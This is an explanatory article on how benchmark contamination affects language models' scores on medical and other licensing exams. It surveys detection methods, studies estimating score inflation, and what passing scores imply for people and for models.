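Similarity doesn't reliably separate copied questions from independently written ones, because there are only so many ways to test a fact. MedMCQA's questions average under 13 words, and two teachers who have never met could both write "Which artery supplies the posteromedial papillary muscle?" A model that trained on one teacher's question would have seen the other's, although neither teacher copied. Long patient cases can vary more, but the diagnosis still limits which symptoms the writer can choose.

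Pal and colleagues filtered out questions that were more than 90% similar, measured by Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This catches a question with one word changed, but not the same question rewritten in a different order, such as "The posteromedial papillary muscle gets its blood from which artery?"

Test preparation causes the same difficulty with people. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, illustrated it in Communications of the ACM in 2023 with the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised on lists of interview questions.

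Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the argument further in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2023. They pointed out that bar exam questions and medical exam questions each come from a narrow range, so they resemble other questions from the same exam more than they resemble the work of lawyers or doctors. If the training data contains any exam questions, even ones that differ from those on the test, the score may therefore overstate how useful the model would be in practice. They also described memorisation as a spectrum. A model trained on so much text has inevitably seen something close to most questions, and can answer them with shallower reasoning than a person would need.

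The argument is convincing about usefulness at work, but it doesn't show that a high score misrepresents how well a model knows what the exam covers. A model that learns which artery supplies which muscle by practicing on thousands of other questions has still learned that fact. Many students learn it the same way, though no student gets through every public question. The first two rows of the table matter most for judging whether a model knows the material, and most detection methods look for one or both of them.

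### Searching the training data

A developer who has the training data can search it for the benchmark's questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data, then picked three random 50-character stretches from each question. It flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training data, and recalculated each score without the flagged questions. The check flagged 39% of the questions in the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and none in the bar exam.

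Narayanan and Kapoor called the method brittle because it would miss a copy with different names and numbers. That depends on how many details differ. In a 500-character question, a 50-character sample can start at 451 places. If a copy differs in one character near the middle, about 11% of the possible samples include that character. The check misses the copy only if all three samples include it, which happens about once in 700 times. But if the copy differs at least once in every 50 characters, the check always misses it. Copies with changed names come close to this when a bar question repeats the parties' names in every sentence, and so do questions a candidate has retold from memory.

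The method can also flag questions that the model has never seen. "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in management?" is a stock sentence in medical exams and appears on many web pages. It has 59 characters without spaces and symbols. If a 500-character question ends with this sentence, the chance that at least one of the three samples falls entirely inside it is about 6%.

Searches that also accept words with similar meanings find text that exact searches miss. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that does this and lists 36 benchmark questions for which only the more flexible search found a suspicious text. One match was a multiple-choice question with cystic fibrosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and Huntington disease among its options. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended measuring how close two texts are in meaning, but they acknowledged that there is no objective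 way to decide how similar is too similar.

### Asking the model to complete a question

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they test the model instead. The simplest way is to give it the first part of a question and ask for the rest. If it continues with the exact wording, including details nobody could guess, the question was almost certainly in its training data. Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 just the title of a programming problem, and it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one.

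*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) combined this test with a web search for questions from India's engineering entrance exam and found signs of contamination in only about 6% of them. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which researchers ask models to pick out the original from a set of paraphrases. Researchers have also asked models to supply a missing wrong option, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that some commercial models could do this with high accuracy.

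A successful completion is strong evidence that the question was in the training data, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it wasn't. The model may have learned the answer from a question it can no longer recite, or its developers may have trained it not to reproduce copyrighted text. The test also works poorly when the training data contained only a reworded version of the question, because the model never saw the wording the researcher is looking for.

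### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) use the order of the questions to test whether a model was trained on a benchmark. The order of questions in a benchmark file usually has no meaning, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign about the same probability to every order. A model trained on the file, where question 2 comes right after question 1, will assign a higher probability to that order than to others.

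The researcher first adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to every token with the questions in their published order, then does the same for many shuffled orders. In the simplest version of the test, with m shuffles,

p = (number of shuffled orders the model finds more likely + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model prefers the published order to all of 99 shuffled ones, p is 0.01. An unusual result of this kind would occur by chance only once in 100 times. To get smaller values without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues cut the file into blocks and calculate for each one

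s = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

They then test whether the average of s across all blocks is above zero.

To check the method, the researchers trained a small model on text in which they had planted ten test sets. One was MMLU's Professional Law questions, which they included 50 times. The method detected that set with a p-value too small for the computer to represent. It reliably detected sets that appeared ten times or more but missed all three that appeared only once. In further experiments, the fewest copies it could detect was around four.

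The researchers then tested real models for contamination with MMLU. In 14 of its 57 files, the question order seemed meaningful, because even models that could not have seen MMLU assigned the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. After excluding those files, they got p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral 7B, which they interpreted as signs of mild contamination.

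A small p-value is better evidence than most other methods provide, because the researcher can calculate how often it would occur by chance. But the test detects only training on a whole file in its original order. Oren and colleagues point out that it can't detect whether a model was trained on the professional exams that MMLU's questions came from. That is probably the more common route of contamination for licensing exams. A developer who shuffles the questions before training also removes the signal, even if unintentionally.

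### Token probabilities and context

Other tests measure how well the model predicts a single text. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (2025) describes two of the best known. The Loss test averages the training penalty, −log p, over all the tokens. A low average suggests the model has seen the text. Min-K% averages the penalty over only the least likely K% of tokens. If K is 20, it uses the 40 least likely tokens of a 200-token question.

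Min-K% makes sense for exam questions. Any model with medical knowledge can predict "heart attack" from the surrounding words, but that knowledge doesn't make a pulse of 118 more likely than 116. If the model assigns 118 a high probability, it may have been trained on that question. But a question can also be predictable for other reasons, such as stock phrases and textbook descriptions, which are common in licensing questions.

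*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduced a different approach, CoDeC. The researcher places a few other items from the same dataset before the question and checks whether the model's predictions get better or worse. The extra items usually improve predictions on a new dataset, because they show the model what to expect, but they tend to disrupt its recall of a dataset it has memorised. The contamination score is the share of questions on which predictions get worse.

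CoDeC also detects training on related data, which helps to find reworded questions. This could be misleading for licensing exams, because a model trained on large question banks might look contaminated on a new exam in the same style.

### How well detection works

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, compared several methods on 11 open models with known training data. They also tested their own version of the context method, which needs only the model's output, not probabilities. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that a dataset the model trained on gets a higher contamination score than one it didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

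| Method | AUC | Training datasets it detects if 5% of false alarms are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.585 | 12% |
| Min-K% | 0.599 | 13% |
| Loss, adjusted for how far a text can be compressed | 0.759 | 15% |
| Word-for-word completion | 0.732 | not reported |
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 70% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | 0.952 | 89% |

The older probability tests do little better than guessing, while the context methods work well. But all the datasets the models had not seen were newer than the models, so part of the difference could come from changes in subject or style over time.

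Lau and colleagues did not have the same success when they tried their method on five leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two Claude models mostly replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the text, which made the test unreliable. On the other three, datasets that the models had probably seen scored about the same as material from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 material on any of the five, although it has been online since 2020. Lau and colleagues think that strong models already predict such text so well that context changes little. So a low score for MMLU is not evidence that a model hasn't seen it.

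Reasoning training makes detection even harder. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a small model on benchmark questions with worked solutions, which raised its average score from 38% to 47%. Several detectors flagged the contamination. The researchers then trained the model further on other questions, using the group-scoring method that DeepSeek used for R1, and all ten detectors became less accurate. The model still scored about five points higher than one that had gone through the same stages without the benchmark questions. The benchmarks covered mathematics and science, but nothing in the method is specific to those subjects.

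*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) found, in a study of Arabic, that translation can also hide contamination. For example, a model could have learned a Polish or Chinese licensing exam question from an English translation, or the reverse.

### Reworded questions in the training data

Spiesberger and colleagues have made the most thorough search for reworded copies so far. They call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They converted a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages into numbers that represent the text's meaning. They then found the closest matches to each test question and had another model judge whether they were duplicates.

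Every question in MBPP, a benchmark of simple programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems, which are harder. OpenAI's 50-character check would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP. Seven published filtering methods together would have removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

They then tested how much such duplicates help by training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, and it rose just as much on the other half, whose questions the model had not seen in any version. The model did not improve on a different set of detective puzzles, although its accuracy on those was close to chance. Training on texts with a similar subject that were not duplicates hardly changed the MuSR score.

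In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed the duplicates with ordinary training data at about the rate they had found for MBPP, four per test question in every 10,000 examples. Adding the duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR by 10 to 11 points. But reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and in one version they lowered the score. Reworded MBPP tasks also raised the score on a second programming benchmark, so in that case the model had learned something more general.

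Nobody ran this experiment on a licensing exam, and MuSR's puzzles follow templates more closely than patient cases do. Still, medical and legal exam questions probably have more reworded copies than most benchmark questions, since an industry produces them. *CoreEval* (2025) cites earlier work in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on benchmarks after training on paraphrased test questions. Question banks are meant to help students improve on new questions by practising similar ones, but a model that improves this way may do better only on the benchmark.

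### Keeping questions away from models

The surest protection is to test a model on questions it cannot have seen. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the only ways to be certain of this are to write a new exam for every test or to keep the questions entirely private.

Private questions also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't repeat the test on another model or check whether the answer key is right, and even the NBME's trials turn up wrong keys. Human candidates have similar complaints. Grover (2026), in *'No notice, no response sheets'*, reports that foreign-trained doctors who took India's licensing exam in a year with a record-low pass rate objected to sudden format changes and to having no way to check their answers. Private questions also may not stay private. A researcher who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to the company that runs it, and candidates who take a secret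 exam remember parts of it.

A paywall protects exam questions less well than keeping them secret. Microsoft and OpenAI tested GPT-4 on USMLE questions that people have to pay for, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this made memorisation less likely. The questions could still have leaked, or someone could have paraphrased them on a free site.

Examiners can also replace the questions regularly. A country that publishes its licensing exam every year gives researchers new questions, such as those in the 2025 Japanese exam, for testing models with older training data. But researchers can't compare one model's score on the 2025 exam with a newer model's score on the 2026 exam unless someone has equated the two exams to account for differences in difficulty. Questions reviewed and tested as thoroughly as the USMLE's are also expensive to replace.

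*CoreEval* automatically updates existing benchmark questions with recent facts. This method suits benchmarks about current events better than licensing exams, which mostly test settled knowledge.

Software can also vary the questions automatically, for example by changing the patient's age, sex and test results each time. This takes little work, and it stops memorising the answer letter from helping. In medicine, though, a small change can alter the right answer. A heart attack is a likely cause of a sudden murmur at 68 but not at 8, so a clinician still has to check the new questions. Variation also protects less than it seems to, because a model can learn the pattern behind a generator's questions once enough of them are in the training data. Some of the MuSR duplicates that raised Olmo 3's score by 20 points were regenerated puzzles of this kind.

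That leaves newly written exams. Narayanan and Kapoor inferred that GPT-4 had taken a new bar exam, because OpenAI had relied on outside collaborators for it. The NextGen bar exam, which is replacing the old one, gives law a larger supply of new material, but the examiners had to publish sample questions years in advance so that law schools and candidates could prepare. New questions also have no record of human results, so a model's score can't be compared with a human average or pass mark until enough candidates have taken the same exam, and by then many of them will have discussed it online.

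## How much of the score comes from having seen the questions

A model can gain nothing from having an exam question in its training data, because it would have answered correctly anyway. To find out how much exposure adds to a score, researchers have to compare the model's results on questions it has seen with its results on similar ones it hasn't. Some have split old benchmarks into questions the model appears to have seen and the rest. Others have used new questions, which they wrote themselves or took from exams held after the model's training data ended.

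### One set of questions in three forms

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers, on 2,576 medical questions from old benchmarks. These were the 1,273 English test questions in MedQA, 1,000 from the Indian collection MedMCQA and 303 from the preparation site MedBullets. Each model got every question in three forms. The first gave the question and four options, as a candidate would see them. The second gave only the question, and the model had to write an answer. The third gave only the options, and the model had to work out the question.

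Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the written answers matched the answer key and whether the reconstructed questions tested the same thing as the originals. The researchers tested it on pairs for which they already knew the right verdict. It accepted 119 of 120 paraphrased questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches. A veterinarian they hired reviewed 50 of its verdicts on written answers, agreeing with 49 and calling the other borderline.

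The first two columns of results below are averages over the twelve models. The last column is for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus, which reconstructed more questions than any other model.

| Questions | Options shown | Options withheld | Reconstructed by Qwen 3.7 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 30.3% |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 21.5% |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 29.4% |
| All 2,576 | 82.3% | 50.9% | 26.8% |

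Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the best MedQA score with the options shown, at 94.7%. The human expert baseline is 87%. The study did not include any Claude or Gemini models, so the best available models may score higher.

### Why accuracy fell without the options

The average score fell by 31.3 points when the researchers withheld the answer options, and every model lost at least 23 points. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, lost 40. A model that remembered a question together with its answer could write the answer without seeing the options, so a fall this large is evidence against the scores coming mainly from remembered pairs of questions and answers. It doesn't rule out a weaker kind of memory, in which a model recognises the right answer only when it sees it beside the question.

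Blind guessing explains about 6 points of the 31-point fall. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 82.3% then corresponds to k = 76.4%. Models can also rule out implausible options before guessing, which probably accounts for a good deal more of the fall.

Some questions also can't be answered without their options. One MedMCQA item reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", but many statements about that tooth are true. The NBME tells its writers to avoid such questions, but MedMCQA has many of them, which may be why accuracy fell further there (by 36 points) than on MedQA (by 29). Even a well-written item can be unfair without its options, because a doctor would lose the point for naming a reasonable treatment that isn't among them.

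Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, even after using software to select questions that a reader could answer from the text alone. Six medical experts graded the models' written answers and discarded 167 of 1,200 because the question was unclear, invalid or outdated. The experts also tended to accept answers based on a different but valid reading of the question, which judge models usually rejected. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not filter their questions, so the 31-point drop overstates how much the models lose on questions that a doctor could fairly answer without options.

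### From a gap in accuracy to an estimate of inflation

Nananukul and Kejriwal used the third form to test for exposure. They reasoned that a model that can reconstruct a question from its four options has probably seen it before. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, reconstructed 9.3%.

The researchers then split each model's questions into those it could reconstruct and those it could not. With the answer options shown, the models averaged 88.4% on the first group and 81.0% on the second, a gap of 7.4 points. Without the options, they averaged 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points.

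A gap in accuracy is not yet an effect on the score, because it applies only to the seen questions. Suppose a model has seen a share c of the questions, and answers a share S of those and a share U of the unseen ones correctly. Its score is

score = c × S + (1 − c) × U = U + c × (S − U)

If the two groups are equally hard, U is what the model would have scored had it seen none of the questions. Exposure has therefore raised the score by

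inflation = c × (S − U)

Multiplying the highest reconstruction rate (c = 0.268) by the average gap (7.4 points) gives an inflation of about 2 points. Using each model's own figures gives slightly lower results.

| Model | Share reconstructed | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 1.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 1.2 points |
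| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 1.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 1.2 points |

Across all twelve models, the estimate ranges from 0.9 to 1.8 points with the options shown and from 1.3 to 3.8 points without them. The gap doubles without the options mostly because scores with the options shown have little room to rise above 81%. In both forms, the odds of a correct answer are about 1.8 times as high on reconstructed questions as on the rest.

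### Reasons to think the estimate is too high

Reconstruction is only a proxy for exposure, because a model can sometimes infer a question from its options. Anyone who knows some cardiology and sees the acute marginal, left anterior descending, left circumflex and posterior descending arteries as options will guess that the question is about which coronary artery is blocked or supplies something. The judge required a reconstruction to test the same knowledge as the original but allowed different wording. On average, accepted reconstructions contained only 18.5% of the original's words, weighted so that rare words counted more.

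Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of real recall and found few. They had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read 120 accepted reconstructions in two separate runs. Both runs rated 107 of the 120 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail from the original. This check is weak, since the prompt had told the models not to invent details about the patient. In a better check, they gave each model the first halves of 180 questions and asked for the rest, sometimes naming the benchmark and sometimes calling it only a medical exam question. If a model had memorised the text, the name should have helped. It made no difference on average, and near-verbatim completions were rare either way (10 of 2,160 with the name and 4 of 2,160 without).

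Easy questions also bias the gap upwards. A question about a fact that every textbook repeats is easier to answer and easier to reconstruct from its options, so S − U includes differences in difficulty as well as exposure. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, those that had reconstructed it were no more likely to answer it correctly than those that had not (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no relationship). On that evidence, the whole 7.4-point gap could come from differences between the questions. But if a popular question reached every developer's training data, all twelve models would benefit from it, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the benefit.

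Faulty answer keys can also help show whether models memorised the answers, because a model reciting a memorised key would give the keyed answer even when it was wrong. With 500 further questions about research abstracts included, there were 107 that all twelve models missed, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same non-keyed option. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as an auditor, judged 65 of the 107 keys to be wrong, outdated or open to dispute. These questions alone are weak evidence against memorisation, because they were selected because the models departed from the key. But the auditor also checked 60 questions drawn at random from those that all twelve models had answered "correctly", and found no faulty keys. If the models often recited keys, a few faulty ones should have turned up there.

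### Reasons to think it is too low

A model may have trained on a question and still fail to reconstruct it. The question then ends up in the "unseen" group, where it raises U, narrows the gap and makes c too small.

The error can be large. Suppose a model has really seen 60% of the questions, and gets 95% of those and 80% of the others right. Its score is 89%, and exposure has inflated it by 9 points. Now suppose the reconstruction test picks up only 27% of the questions, all of them really seen. The remaining 73% consist of 33% seen and 40% unseen, and the model's accuracy on them is

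(0.33 × 95% + 0.40 × 80%) / 0.73 = 86.8%

The measured gap is 8.2 points, so the estimated inflation is 0.27 × 8.2, or 2.2 points. A true effect of 9 points would produce results much like Nananukul and Kejriwal's.

A realistic value of c is hard to estimate. Lasik and colleagues searched the web for questions from the autumn 2023 edition of the LEK, the final exam for Polish medical graduates, and had a language model inspect the best result for each. Of 194 pages, 169 contained the question or an equivalent one, but only 36 also gave the correct answer. Many of the others belonged to paid preparation sites that show the question and hide the answer. So the share of questions a model could have seen is 87% if exposure means the question alone, or 19% if it means the question with its answer. Both figures could be too low, because the search covered only one page per question. Further analysis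 of old benchmarks is unlikely to settle this, so tests on new questions matter more.

### Rewritten and new questions at Swansea

In spring 2024 a team at Swansea University Medical School tested whether examiners could stop students from cheating with ChatGPT by writing new questions for every sitting, which might work if ChatGPT mostly repeats material from its training data. They found no sign that it would have worked (Newton, Summers and colleagues, 2025, *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?*).

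The team first tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, on public sample papers. It got 94 of 100 questions right on the British medical licensing exam and 107 of 119 on the USMLE Step 1. For all the British questions and 27 of the American ones, three team members each wrote a separate version, changing as much as they could (the patient, the wording, the options and their order) while testing the same knowledge. Doctors or a subject expert checked the rewrites. GPT-4o scored 93%, 91% and 95% on the three sets of British rewrites. On the 27 American questions, which the team had chosen to include many with pictures, it got 20 originals right, and 23, 19 and 23 in the three sets of rewrites. Across these 127 questions, it scored 89.8% on the originals and 90.3% on the rewrites.

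GPT-4o answered 85% of the British questions correctly in all four versions. It got one question, on shingles affecting the eye, wrong every time. A consistent error like this looks more like a gap in knowledge than a failure to recognise the wording.

Having seen the original can still help with a reworded question, so the team also wrote 62 questions not based on existing ones, some with images from a private collection. GPT-4o got 60 right, or 96.8% (the paper prints 98.8%). The writers aimed to match the style and difficulty of the real exams but did not test them on students, so the questions may have been easier. With 62 questions, the margin of error is also several percentage points. Still, a model that relied heavily on having seen the questions could hardly have scored 97%.

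Changing the format did lower GPT-4o's score sharply. The team wrote 14 more pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair tested the same fact, but one gave the options in words and the other gave them as letters on a labelled picture. GPT-4o got 13 right in words and 2 with the labels. Both versions were new, so novelty can't explain the difference.

### Medical exams held after training ended

Exam boards write better new questions than researchers can, and real candidates answer them. In the clearest comparison, Liu and colleagues tested models on the Japanese medical licensing exams of 2019 and 2025, chosen because the first came before the models' training cutoffs and the second came after. They turned off web search for three of the models, but Grok-4 didn't allow this, so they could only tell it not to search. The scores below combine results for questions with and without images.

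| Model | Training data ended | 2019 exam | 2025 exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 95.9% | 96.3% |

The four models averaged 96.4% on the old exam and 96.3% on the new one. Liu and colleagues rely on the date the Japanese health ministry released the 2025 questions, in April, but candidates sat the exam in February. Only Claude Opus 4.1 could therefore have trained on early discussions of it.

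The new exam was also a little easier for people, which could mask a small loss from unfamiliarity. At least 90% of students answered correctly on 60% of the 2025 questions, compared with 51% of the 2019 questions. Reweighting the 2025 results to the 2019 mix of easy, moderate and difficult questions lowers the models' average to 96.0%, which would make the loss 0.4 points. Chance variation in the questions adds a margin of at most 2.6 points either way. Having seen the questions is therefore unlikely to raise these models' scores on this exam by more than about 3 points.

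A second case is Brazil's new national exam for graduating doctors, ENAMED. It was first held in October 2025, at least six months after the training data cutoffs of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* reports that the models averaged 94.3%, 93.9% and 91.9% over five runs without web access. These scores measure performance on unseen questions, but the exam has no earlier editions to show whether the models score higher on questions they could have seen.

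Item 77, on health and culture among indigenous peoples, had D as its answer in the preliminary key. All ten leading models in the study chose B, and the examiners later corrected the key to B. The models had therefore not copied their answer from the key as first published, though this doesn't show how they reached it.

In Poland, Lasik and colleagues tested open models on English versions of the final exams for doctors and dentists, in editions up to spring 2026. The models, which can't search the web unless someone connects them to a search tool, showed no visible decline on recent editions. To estimate contamination, the researchers also asked the models to pick an original Polish question from among altered copies. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, the estimate was about 18% for the 2015 edition and between 13.5% and 18% for the 2026 edition. The model cannot have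 trained on the 2026 questions, so the estimate for that edition must be a false positive, and the 2015 estimate is hardly any higher.

Lasik and colleagues note that LEK questions repeat, or return in very similar form, in consecutive years. So even when an exam is new, a model trained on past exams may have seen very similar questions, just as a well-prepared student has.

### Evidence from outside medicine

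Fewer tests of this kind exist for other professions. Reasoning models scored up to 97.6% on mock finance exams that were fairly new and behind a paywall, but Patel and colleagues warn that paraphrases or discussions of the questions may have reached the training data, so their result is suggestive at best.

The broadest evidence comes from *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of 480 multiple-choice questions on 116 occupations, from electricians to flight attendants. It isn't a licensing exam, but its questions come from similar sources, namely texts by regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations. The researchers compared each model's scores on questions from passages published before and after its training cutoff. Without web access, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on the newer passages. However, very few passages are newer than the latest models, so the comparison provides very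 little evidence about those models. Newer passages may also restate old rules that the models saw in training.

Such tests have to exclude web access, because a model that can look up the source will do well on new questions regardless of what it remembers. On the same benchmark, the highest score without web access was 62.4%, by Claude Opus 4.6, while leading models with a search tool reached 78% to 80%.

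In law, new material did hurt a model. Law professors have given their own exams to successive OpenAI models, and TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing* (2026) reports that o3 got its worst grade in administrative law. The professors attribute this to the fall of the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024, after o3's training data ended. The law itself had changed, which would also cause trouble for a lawyer who hadn't kept up. Licensing exams mostly avoid this problem by testing settled knowledge.

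### Why programming contests went differently

The best-known example of a model failing on new questions comes from programming. In March 2023 the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the model had been equally good at both sets, the chance of its ten successes all being in the older set would have been about 1 in 185,000. In their essay on GPT-4 and professional benchmarks, Narayanan and Kapoor found that the change came at the model's training cutoff. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 and none published after 12 September.

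In the inflation formula, S is then 100% and U is zero. GPT-4 would score 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of old and new problems, entirely because it had seen the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably took this as a warning about OpenAI's other results, including the bar exam score.

But contests and licensing exams test different things. People who set contest problems try to come up with something competitors haven't met, so even an easy new problem usually needs a new combination of ideas. An exam committee looks for new ways to ask about facts that every competent candidate should know, and those facts appear in thousands of documents whether or not the question itself does.

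Programming contests and licensing exams are also scored differently. A contest program usually earns nothing if it fails any hidden test. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model gets full credit even if it can only rule out the three wrong answers. Partial knowledge that would earn zero on Codeforces can therefore earn a high mark on a licensing exam.

GPT-4 was also bad at contest programming, ranking below the 5th percentile of Codeforces competitors in OpenAI's own technical report. Having seen a question can raise a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong, so the inflation is at most c × (100% − U). When U is near zero, the inflation can be very large. When U is 96%, as on the new Japanese exam, even a model that had seen every question could gain at most 4 points. Later models do well at contest programming too. In September 2025, OpenAI's reasoning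 models solved all 12 problems at that year's world finals of the main university programming contest.

### What exposure can and cannot explain

For the leading models of 2025 and 2026, having seen the particular questions probably adds zero to three points to a medical exam score in the nineties. The estimate from old benchmarks is about two points, which could be too high or too low, but the Japanese results make a much larger effect hard to believe. The USMLE pass mark is around 60% of questions, so these models would pass even without that advantage.

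The same few points mattered more in 2022 and 2023, when models scored close to the pass mark. They also matter when two models differ by a point on MedQA, because one developer's training data may simply contain more of the test. Weaker models have more to gain from having seen the questions. GPT-OSS 20B scored 11.6 points higher on the questions it could reconstruct than on the rest, about twice the gap for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

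The format of the questions has a far larger effect than their age. Lasik and colleagues altered thousands of Polish exam questions, for example by asking for every true statement or by replacing the right option with "none of the answers is correct". The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77.3% to 47.0%. Part of the fall is because the altered questions are harder, as a model has to get a whole set of statements right to earn the point. They also found little sign of contamination in the same exams, so they doubt that exposure explains the fall.

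None of this shows whether a model learned medicine from textbooks or learned much of it from question banks. A new exam's questions aren't in the training data, but thousands of older questions on the same facts may be. To measure the effect of the older questions, a developer would have to find every practice question, including reworded copies, and then train a large model twice, once with them and once without.

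## What a passing score says about a person and about a model

The leading models would pass a medical licensing exam made up entirely of questions they had never seen. When a person passes, a medical board goes on to let them treat patients, so it concludes far more than that they can answer questions. Whether the same conclusion is justified for a model depends on what supports it for a person, and much of that support comes from outside the exam.

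### From answers to a licence

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a test score. The same score can support one conclusion and not another, so a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, an essay by the assessment company No More Marking, gives cheating as the obvious example. If a candidate saw the exam paper the night before, nobody can infer anything from full marks.

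The measurement researcher Michael Kane proposed treating the interpretation of a test score as an argument in which every step needs its own evidence. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) applies Kane's four steps to language models.

| Step | Inference | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From the candidate's answers to a score | The answer key is wrong |
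| Generalisation | From this score to the score on all the questions examiners could have set | The exam is too short |
| Extrapolation | From exam questions to professional work | The work needs abilities the exam doesn't test |
| Decision | From expected work to a licence | The pass mark is in the wrong place |

The argument is only as strong as its weakest step, so even a flawless answer key doesn't show that high scorers are good with patients.

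### Scores and outcomes among doctors

For people, scoring and generalisation are in good shape. Committees check the answer keys, and trial statistics expose many of the remaining mistakes. *The MIR 2018 Exam*, an analysis of Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training, calculated a Cronbach's alpha of 0.944 from the answers of 3,868 doctors. Alpha estimates how well candidates' scores would agree with their scores on another set of similar questions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The typical error in one candidate's score is then

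SD × √(1 − 0.944) = 0.24 SD

where SD is the standard deviation of all candidates' scores. Someone who is a full standard deviation above a pass mark would almost certainly pass with other questions too.

Extrapolation is harder to check, because researchers have to connect exam results with what happened to patients years later. John Norcini and colleagues did this for nearly 200,000 Pennsylvania hospital stays between 2017 and 2019 for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes or chronic lung disease. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's average USMLE score was associated with 5.51% lower odds of the patient dying in hospital. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) presented this as further support for the exam's role in licensing.

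In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Their sample had 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, and they adjusted for factors including the patients' age, diagnosis and other illnesses. The estimate hardly changed. The odds of death were 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in score, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 11%.

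In that sample, 2.66% of patients died. Odds 6% lower would bring this down to 2.51%, or about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (interval 0.3 to 2.9). Across a country's hospitals that would be many lives, if the scores reflect something that causes the difference. But a score is a weak predictor of what will happen to any one doctor's patients. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death, and exam scores can explain only part of that.

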